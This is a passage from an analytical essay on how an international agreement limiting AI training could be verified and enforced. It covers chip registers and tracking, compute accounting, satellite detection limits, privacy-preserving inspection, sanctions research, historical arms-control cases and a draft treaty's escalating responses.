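Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply this reasoning to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. They break verification down into four questions:

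- Did the declared work happen as the state said it did?
- Does the declared work obey the rules?
- Did the declared chips do any other work?
- Does the state have chips that it did not declare?

A violator will cheat where the checks are weakest. If the checks catch 90 per cent of violations on three of these questions and 40 per cent on the fourth, *p* is about 0.4. But different methods aimed at the same question reinforce each other. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5 per cent, because only one violation in eight would escape all three.

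Verification starts with each state declaring who owns large numbers of AI chips, where the chips are and what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could set up a register of owners and locations in less than a year, although millions of chips were already in use and, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. The register's accuracy would depend on what is reported. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, notes that existing rules in the EU, the United States and China rely partly on self-reporting, which does not replace outside checks.

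New chips are easier to register than old ones, because inspectors can count them at the factory. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these sites could record each chip and follow it through packaging and shipping to a registered data centre.

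After delivery, someone has to check that the chips stay where they were delivered. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that US officials, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year to establish where a chip is, whether its user is legitimate and what it is used for. Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for export controls, but suggest that the same checks could also help monitor an international agreement.

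Inspectors at the data centre count a random sample of the declared chips and install cameras to show whether anyone moves them between visits. This requires permission to enter but no new technology. Remote checks would reduce the number of visits. A chip can answer a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within one millisecond puts it within 150 kilometres of the server, since no signal travels faster than light. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take at least two years to become trustworthy, because existing chips probably could not withstand tampering by a capable state.

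The next step is to measure what the chips do. Meters can record the chips' power use, and network devices can sample the data passing between them. The inspecting state then uses a method called compute accounting, in which it adds up how much work the chips could have done, subtracts what the declared work required, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation.

Suppose a state declares 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and inspectors can account for 97 per cent of their working time over 90 days. The missing 3 per cent is equivalent to 3,000 chips running for the full 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum, the unexplained time is enough for about 9 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). That is less than 1 per cent of a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but about nine times a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A measurement error this small is therefore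 tolerable under a high limit but could hide a violation of a low one.

Baker and colleagues warn that precise accounting might require manufacturing and installing millions of sensors or network devices, one for every chip. The most thorough network devices would also require companies to redesign equipment next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enter or leave a cluster, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still need other checks to establish whether the cluster's work was correct and allowed.

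Inspectors can test whether the declared work is real by rerunning samples of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each copy, a short string that ties the developer to the copy's contents without revealing them. Inspectors later choose stretches of the run at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats each stretch from the copy saved at its start, using the declared data and code. The result should roughly match the next saved copy.

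If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false and inspectors rerun *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 5 per cent of the stretches are false, rerunning 50 at random would catch at least one with a probability of about 92 per cent, and rerunning 100 would raise that to more than 99 per cent. Random samples can thus replace a full repetition of the run. This calculation assumes that a false stretch always fails the test, but Baker and colleagues list detecting convincing fakes among the problems researchers have yet to solve.

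A model may break the rules even if its records are accurate. If an agreement forbids dangerous abilities, inspectors have to test for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), which updates Scher and Thiergart's work, still describes evaluating frontier systems as a difficult problem. A limit on training operations is easier to check, but the number of operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

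The remaining methods rely on people. A whistleblower programme could show employees part of what their company has declared, give them regular meetings with inspectors, and reward them for reporting a falsehood. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 insiders each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one would report it. With 30 insiders, the chance would be 26 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because colleagues influence each other and a state can choose loyal ones. The number of people who know about a project will also shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

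Finally, national intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's permission. They can check whether a declaration is complete, which no inspection of declared sites can do. Their evidence is harder for other governments to verify, and a state may not want to reveal how it collected the evidence.

### How ready the methods are

The three main reports on verification differ in their assumptions about the violator and the politics, and in how soon they expect the methods to work.

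| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The rules cover thousands of chips used for months, and the violator is a state determined to hide what it does | Developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve fast, and treaties may cover secret military and intelligence uses | The violator is a state willing to spend billions on cheating, but the major powers strongly support the agreement |
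| Usable soon | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Checks on jointly funded projects, and some checks that rely on staff | Site inspections at once, and a chip register within a year |
| Not ready yet | Security features in chips, network devices and power sensors | Rules on data-centre computation, which could become checkable within five years of serious effort | Secure remote location of chips (at least two years) and most other technical methods |

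The main disagreement is over how much verification can rely on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence among six largely separate layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone, but they say it is unclear how effective these three would be. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. Harack and colleagues think an agreement can't depend on these methods, because staff are too unreliable and the security problems too serious. The disagreement matters most for an agreement signed in the next year or two, because these methods could start soonest.

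Estimates of how long the technical work would take also vary. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, while new features inside chips would take several years. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop one such device and another year to produce and install it. All these periods begin when governments commit money and people, so the tools may not exist in December 2026 even though the reports date from 2024 and 2025. The reports aren't fully independent, because Scher and one of Baker's co-authors also contributed to Harack's report.

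Chinese and Western researchers have since worked on the question together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) distinguishes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In the chain described above, inspections and interviews are forms of oversight, commitments and reruns supply proof, and power sensors and network devices are part of the infrastructure. According to the paper, these mechanisms vary in maturity, and arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies. The paper shows that researchers from both sides can agree on an agenda, but an agreement between the two governments to open their data centres would be a much larger step.

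### Undeclared chips and the falling threshold

Checks on declared chips achieve little if a state has enough undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide chip control into three problems: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, monitoring every new chip, and finding existing undeclared chips. They sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements by problem and found that the proposals concentrate on chips already being monitored.

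Undeclared chips are the hardest problem because there is no drastic fallback. The authorities can cut power to a known site if monitoring fails there, and they can halt production at a handful of factories if they lose track of new chips, but neither step reveals a site they haven't found.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Locating the chips is harder. The sites Epoch AI identified hold only 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking only for large ones.

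Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for the computing capacity of about 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller data centres are much harder to detect because they look more like ordinary commercial buildings and there are many more candidates to check. By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

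The 10,000-chip limit rests on a single analysis of satellite images. Its software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four smaller sites. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the figure applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state conceals its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart, who assume such a state, suggest that searches may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they prefer tracking chips to searching for sites.

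How much this matters depends on the size of the training runs an agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals set a strict limit. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. The table shows roughly how long H100 chips would take to reach each limit, again at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Number of chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
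|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Available detection methods suit a limit of 10²⁷ operations fairly well, because a site small enough to escape notice would need many years to exceed it. They are poorly suited to a limit of 10²⁴, which a thousand chips could reach in a month, because satellites would probably miss a site of that size. Scher and colleagues would monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, which makes their plan far more demanding than the proposals with higher limits. If developers can train one model across many sites, as Harack and colleagues assume, they could commit even a large violation without using a large building.

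Better algorithms make compliance harder to check every year. States would limit the number of operations used to train a model as a substitute for limiting what the model can do. When researchers learn to train an equally capable model with half the operations, states have to halve the limit to keep excluding models of that capability.

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which 10,000 H100s could perform in about ten months. If the halving continued at that rate, 1,250 of the same chips could produce the ability in ten months two years from now, and about 160 could four years from now. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

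For this reason Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to keep any particular ability out of reach forever. They think it could let governments see the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build the same thing. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. To check limits on experiments, inspectors would again have to monitor research, which is the hardest activity for them to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores such checks, warns that work on verification could help evaders.

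### What inspection gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a trade-off between transparency and security prevents many agreements. Inspectors need enough access to confirm that a state is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the organisations that protected his regime.

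The trade-off can rule out a deal. In a hypothetical example, an agreement is worth 10 to the state under inspection, and its rival will sign only if *p* is at least 0.67.

| Type of inspection | Chance of catching a violation (*p*) | Security cost to the inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and satellites | 0.3 | 0 |
| Visits to data centres | 0.6 | 4 |
| Full access to models and code | 0.9 | 30 |

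The inspected state could accept visits, but they would not satisfy its rival. Full access would satisfy the rival but harm the inspected state three times as much as the agreement would benefit it. The states therefore cannot reach a deal, although both might prefer one to a race. They could agree if a new technique reduced the harm from full access to less than 10, the agreement's value to the inspected state.

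AI makes the trade-off severe in one respect, because an inspector could take a model by copying its weights, which isn't possible with a missile. Chatham House's claim that China cannot accept inspections of weights and training processes reflects this danger. The location of chips is also sensitive if armed forces depend on them, since an enemy could attack the sites. Baker and colleagues think this objection is weaker, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

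Privacy-preserving verification aims to reduce the sensitive information that full access would expose. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. If that were true of everything inspectors need to know, states would not have to choose between verification and secrecy.

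Harack and colleagues describe two ways to get close to this ideal. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. The other uses network devices that make cryptographic commitments to all the data passing through them. In both designs, the inspected state later submits the data to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Computers there check the data against the commitments and the rules, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The output can be as short as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, so a small version of the idea already works between partners that trust each other.

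Rivals would have more reason to doubt the equipment. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by itself and its competitor AMD. An inspector also can't fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it. Simpler devices outside the chip are easier for both sides to check, but someone still has to build and guard them. An inspected state that sees the test questions in advance can prepare its model to pass, while one that doesn't has to trust that the questions extract nothing beyond the test result, although a one-word result can carry little stolen information.

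More fundamentally, cryptography can verify only computations that someone submits to it. Dong's claim may hold for a declared training run, but even a perfect proof of that run provides no information about chips at another site. Inspectors can look for those only by tracking chips, visiting buildings, talking to staff or spying, all of which can reveal other information. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no real system will match the ideal. They also consider checks on AI in weapons very limited today and expect them to remain limited even after five years of effort. Privacy-preserving methods could therefore greatly reduce the trade-off for declared work in civilian data centres, but they do not remove it.

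### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best-known ban that states accepted without verification. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but provides for no routine inspections. Harack and colleagues give two reasons. First, the great powers doubted that a secret violation would seriously threaten them, because they considered biological weapons less useful than chemical or nuclear ones. Second, offensive and defensive research look much alike, so effective inspections would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

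The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Much of the truth came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the convention opened for signature.

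The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Former members of the Soviet programme later said that their superiors believed the American one had continued in secret. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped, so its compliance did little to reassure the Soviet Union.

Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators tried to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not reliably expose violators and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. These objections reflect Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting violations and protecting the inspected state's security.

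The Soviet case supports the use of human sources, since a defector revealed what satellites and diplomatic questions had not. But such sources can be slow. Pasechnik defected seventeen years after the convention was signed, and a violator of an AI agreement might need only months. The United States could tolerate the uncertainty because its nuclear weapons deterred an attack. A government that believes AI could give its rival a decisive advantage has no such protection, and is more likely to insist on verification before it signs. States insisted on verification for chemical weapons, and took decades to agree on a ban.

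### Checking without a central inspectorate

The United States and China could check each other's compliance without an international agency. They could send their own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under some nuclear agreements, and use their own intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that other countries could rely on the rivalry between the two, because each has a strong interest in exposing the other's violations. National governments may also be better suited to intelligence work than an international agency, because they have decades of experience and an agency with permission to spy would create a new risk for every member.

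States would have to do some of the work jointly. Both sides would need to build and guard a neutral data centre, and the states that host chip factories would have to share their production records. A body could perform these limited technical tasks without the power to command anyone. It would also have to deal with chips that a violator could rent in countries outside the agreement. Keeping AI hardware concentrated in cooperative countries would reduce that problem.

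With methods available now or within about a year, two willing powers could register chips, track new ones from the factory, inspect declared sites, protect whistleblowers and search for large hidden sites. These measures would probably make a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP risky, since such a run would occupy 100,000 H100s for about ten months. They would not allow the two powers to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor small research projects or find out how an army uses its models.

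Without a central body, the two states would also have to interpret the evidence themselves. An electricity reading that doesn't match the declared work could result from a violation, a faulty meter or an honest mistake. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly tough responses. The inspecting state could ask for clarification, then investigate, demand closer checks at one site, ask for a temporary shutdown there, or impose a partial penalty. It might also be unclear whether a company had acted alone or with its government's support. If the agreement obliged governments to report violations on their own territory, a government that failed to report one would itself come under suspicion.

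The inspected state could reject each of these demands, and no court could compel it to accept them. Baker and colleagues note that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. That would worry a violator only if it expected to lose something as a result. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops at detection and does not determine what response would be enough to deter a state from cheating.

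## Who punishes a violator, and when the threat is credible

A breach does the violator no harm until somebody responds to it. Other states have to find evidence, attribute the breach to a government, decide on a response, impose it, and keep it up until the violator changes course. If each of these five steps succeeds four times in five, punishment succeeds in only about one case in three.

Courts and police connect these steps within a country, but between states each step can fail separately. A suspect state can deny the evidence, as the Soviet Union did over Sverdlovsk, and its allies can keep doubting that evidence because no court obliges them to accept it. Each government decides whether to impose a penalty, and the violator may absorb the loss, find new suppliers or retaliate.

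### Countermeasures and the Security Council

International law lets a wronged state respond with countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation owed to the violator, but are lawful because they answer an earlier breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. The injured state must first ask the violator to stop and must offer to negotiate, although it may act at once if the matter is urgent. Its response may not involve force, must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and must end when the violator complies. States can also take unfriendly steps that break no rule, such as cutting aid or refusing visas, without proving any breach.

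In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from moving its Paris passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States responded by ordering Air France to suspend its flights to Los Angeles. The two governments went to arbitration, and the tribunal held that the United States had been entitled to respond this way. The system worked because the stakes were small, the victim was obvious and both sides agreed to let a tribunal decide.

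An AI breach would probably have none of these advantages. A secret training run endangers many states without injuring any one in particular, and the Commission left open whether states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures. An AI treaty could close that gap by listing the permitted responses in advance, but the accused state could still deny the breach and call the response illegal.

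The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and some treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, send grave cases to it. But a permanent member can block action against itself, as the United States did in the Nicaragua case, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council votes on peaceful settlement. Permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies.

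Negotiators have sometimes got round a veto by making punishment the default. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to prevent their return. Similarly, in the World Trade Organization (WTO), retaliation goes ahead unless every member votes against it (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*). Under the WTO's predecessor, either side in a dispute could block a ruling. Such a rule can remove the need for a collective decision to punish, but governments still have to carry out the punishment.

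### Waiting for others to punish

Punishment has its own free-rider problem. A government that imposes sanctions loses trade and risks retaliation, while every state that wants the rule kept benefits, so each would prefer that others do the punishing.

Suppose ten states have agreed to a limit and one breaks it. The violator will comply again if it loses at least 20. Each of the other nine can inflict a loss of 4 on the violator while losing 3 itself, so five of them have to act. Each of the nine gains 5 if the violator complies, so punishment is worthwhile for the group, which would gain 45 and lose only 15. But a single state gains by joining in only if exactly four others are already committed, because its sanctions would fail with fewer and be unnecessary with more. It is therefore stable for five states to punish the violator, and equally stable for none to.

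A large state can break this deadlock. If one government could inflict the whole loss of 20 while losing 12 itself, and would gain 30 from compliance, it would act alone and the others would benefit without contributing. Sanctions work roughly this way in practice. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States accounts for almost half of all sanctions cases in most years, and the European Union for about a tenth.

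If the United States or China broke an AI agreement between them, the other would usually have the most to lose. It could not expect another country to punish the violator, so it would not be tempted to wait. But if it needed help from third countries, the free-rider problem would return, since each of them could profit by trading with the violator.

### Whether penalties make treaties work

The broadest evidence on penalties comes from a 2022 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which Steven Hoffman and colleagues concluded that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. Only about 82 reported enough detail to combine statistically, as co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis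 covered 53 treaties. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which expresses how far a result lies from zero relative to its uncertainty.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. An enforcement mechanism here lets a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific consequence, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body. Trade treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement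 mechanism.

This finding can't show that adding penalties to a treaty would make it work. Governments choose which treaties get penalties, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of penalties if governments add them mainly where they already intend to comply, and understates it if they add them where cheating is most tempting. A Z-statistic also grows with the size of a study, so it is a poor measure of how much good a treaty did. An average of zero across a field can include some treaties that worked and others that did harm.

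The study is also limited as a guide to AI governance because it tested penalties that a legal authority can deliver, rather than retaliation by individual states. Its poor result for transparency suggests that exposure alone achieves little, but inspections can still be useful because nobody can punish a breach they haven't found.

An older dispute is about why governments comply at all. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor and former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Chayes argued in the early 1990s that states keep most of their treaty promises without any threat of punishment. They thought most breaches have innocent causes: the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed. They argued that sanctions are costly, fall mainly on weak countries and can start a long series of reprisals. They preferred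 to manage breaches by clarifying the rule, giving technical and financial help, and making each state's conduct more visible.

Downs and his co-authors accept that compliance is high but argue that this may be because treaties ask little of states. They compare treaties to school orchestras that cut their rehearsals and still make few mistakes, perhaps because they switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. The useful measure is therefore a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

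In one model, two countries would each set tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no agreement. If either cheats on an agreement, the other abandons it for a time. A 5 per cent cut in tariffs survives if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the countries cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

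Arms control offers some support. The second strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides had planned anyway. The Washington Naval Treaty required much more of its members, and they cheated. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit by about 3,000 tons. These differences are too large to be explained by ambiguous wording in the treaty. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics limited its response to some that it knew of or suspected.

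The missile and warhead treaties of 1987 and 1991 are some evidence against this view, because they made deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that its old plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. They may be right, but their reply also exposes a weakness in their argument. A treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe, so it is easy to call a treaty shallow after states have kept it.

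Each account would apply to different breaches of an AI agreement. A government that lacks the staff to inspect its data centres needs help, and a company that counts its training operations differently from the inspectors needs a clearer rule. But a state that hides 100,000 chips needs a reason to fear discovery. A ban on training runs that companies already carry out would be a deep commitment, and the tariff model implies that it would need heavy penalties. Downs and his co-authors don't think those penalties have to come from a central authority, and they suspect that the most effective ones may be decentralised.

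### How often sanctions work

Economic sanctions are the most common penalty that states impose without going to war. By a widely cited count of cases between 1914 and 2006, they achieved their political aims about a third of the time (Iacoviello, 2025, *International Economic Sanctions*). The political scientist Robert Pape put the rate much lower, because he attributed many apparent successes to other causes, such as military pressure. The rate rises above half if researchers also count threats that worked before anyone imposed sanctions. This figure is more relevant to an AI agreement, since a penalty is meant to deter cheating.

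How often sanctions succeed depends heavily on their aim. Felbermayr and colleagues draw on a database of 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023. Of the 455 cases in which human rights were a stated aim, about 40 per cent ended in full or partial success, 5 per cent in a settlement and 15 per cent in failure, while the rest were still in force. Sanctions meant to prevent a war succeeded more often than those meant to end one. Attempts to destabilise a government frequently failed. These figures probably overstate how well sanctions work, because the outcomes recorded in the database are based on public documents and announcements by the governments that imposed the sanctions.

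Sanctions reliably damage the target's economy, but its government can often tolerate the damage or escape part of it. China and India bought 26 per cent of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 per cent in early 2023, after European buyers largely withdrew. Gradual pressure makes escape easier. Iacoviello argues that the mild sanctions of 2014 to 2022 gave Russia time to prepare for harsher ones, much as the League of Nations gave Italy time in 1935 when it sanctioned Italy for invading Ethiopia but did not restrict oil.

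*A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) combined 37 studies and found that sanctions succeed more often when the countries traded heavily and had good relations beforehand, and when the penalties came quickly. The United States and China trade heavily but do not have good relations. They also differ from most pairs in the data, because large states usually sanction smaller ones. The evidence is therefore a better guide to what the two could do to a third country than to what either could do to the other.

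Penalties also have to stop when the violator complies, because a government that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has no reason to give in. Iacoviello notes that many recent measures, including the limits on China's access to advanced chip-making technology, look permanent. Governments cannot threaten to punish a future breach with restrictions they already impose for other reasons.

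### North Korea, Iran and Syria

Three cases show that punishment can come long after detection, even when the violator is far weaker than the states that want to stop it.

| | North Korea | Iran | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a breach | Undeclared plutonium, 1992 | Undeclared enrichment site, 2002 | Sarin attack near Damascus, August 2013 |
| Main actors | United States, then the Security Council | Security Council, United States, EU, Israel | United States and Russia, then treaty members |
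| Time to the first major response | 2 years to a deal, 14 to UN sanctions | 4 years to UN sanctions | 24 days to a disarmament deal |
| Outcome | Nuclear weapons | A deal that lapsed, then air strikes | All declared weapons destroyed, but undeclared ones in doubt and more attacks |

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analysed samples and concluded that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced it would leave the treaty. The agency referred the case to the Security Council, which only urged North Korea to reconsider. The United States considered bombing the reactor site but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. A deal in 1994 froze the plutonium programme in return for fuel and the promise of new reactors, but it collapsed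 in 2002.

UN sanctions came too late to stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The UN imposed sanctions within five days of the test. Later rounds were among the harshest ever imposed, but North Korea carried out five more tests. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

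An opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges. From 2012, US and EU sanctions sharply reduced Iran's oil income. In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Breaking such a deal also makes the punisher's next threat less credible.

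On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes did great damage, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered the automatic return of UN sanctions, which took effect in late September. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions, because they returned by default unless the Security Council voted otherwise, but both countries declared them invalid.

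Syria moved fastest under an immediate military threat. After the sarin attack of 21 August 2013 killed hundreds of people, the United States prepared to strike. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year. Russia's help was essential because Russia had influence in Damascus and wanted to prevent an American attack.

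Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme. Its forces used chlorine from 2014 and sarin again in April 2017. A joint investigation by the UN and the convention's organisation blamed the government, and Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the 2017 sarin attack. A year later, after another suspected chemical attack, it struck Syria again with Britain and France. In 2018 the convention's members, none of whom has a veto there, voted to let its organisation assign blame. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

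States imposed severe punishments in all three cases, so these cases don't support the idea that only a global authority can punish. But the punishments came late or failed to secure full compliance, and the quickest results came from a government willing to use force against a state that could do little to retaliate. Most of the responses in the table took years, while a large secret training run might take ten months.

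### A treaty with escalating responses

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty contains the most detailed plan for punishing a breach of an AI agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an Executive Council, which could admit others later, and a technical body would run the monitoring.

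The timetable is much shorter than in past treaties. A state under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council ordered an inspection, the host would have to open the suspect site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These range from cyberattacks on AI projects to seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, states would have to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before taking protective actions.

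This design could work against most countries, but the Council decides by consensus. If the United States or China were suspected of cheating, it could therefore block both the inspection and the finding against it. The draft models its inspection rules on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is stricter on paper because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it.

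The draft deals with this gap by letting any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. It may take protective actions without the Council's approval, and the Council reviews them afterwards. The other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it. Each of the two leading powers would therefore have to enforce the agreement against the other itself. The promise not to retaliate would also need enforcing, just after one nuclear power had attacked another's data centres.

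States outside the coalition would face the same sequence of responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft, hopes that few would stay out. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with costs, while outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and could not sell AI services to members. Members would also forbid their own citizens and companies to assist banned research abroad, so that researchers could not escape the rules by moving. MIRI concedes that outsiders would still be a burden, because the coalition would have to monitor them all, and that a few experts who moved could speed up a foreign programme considerably.

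A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be targeted afterwards. These conditions address the weakness Canada exposed in the Kyoto Protocol when it withdrew without penalty. They would also make joining nearly irreversible, which may put off the states whose membership matters most.

The legal basis for acting against outsiders is doubtful too. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. But the Charter mentions that right in connection with an armed attack, most lawyers would extend it no further than an imminent one, and training a model is neither. A Security Council resolution could authorise action against an outsider, if all five permanent members allowed it.

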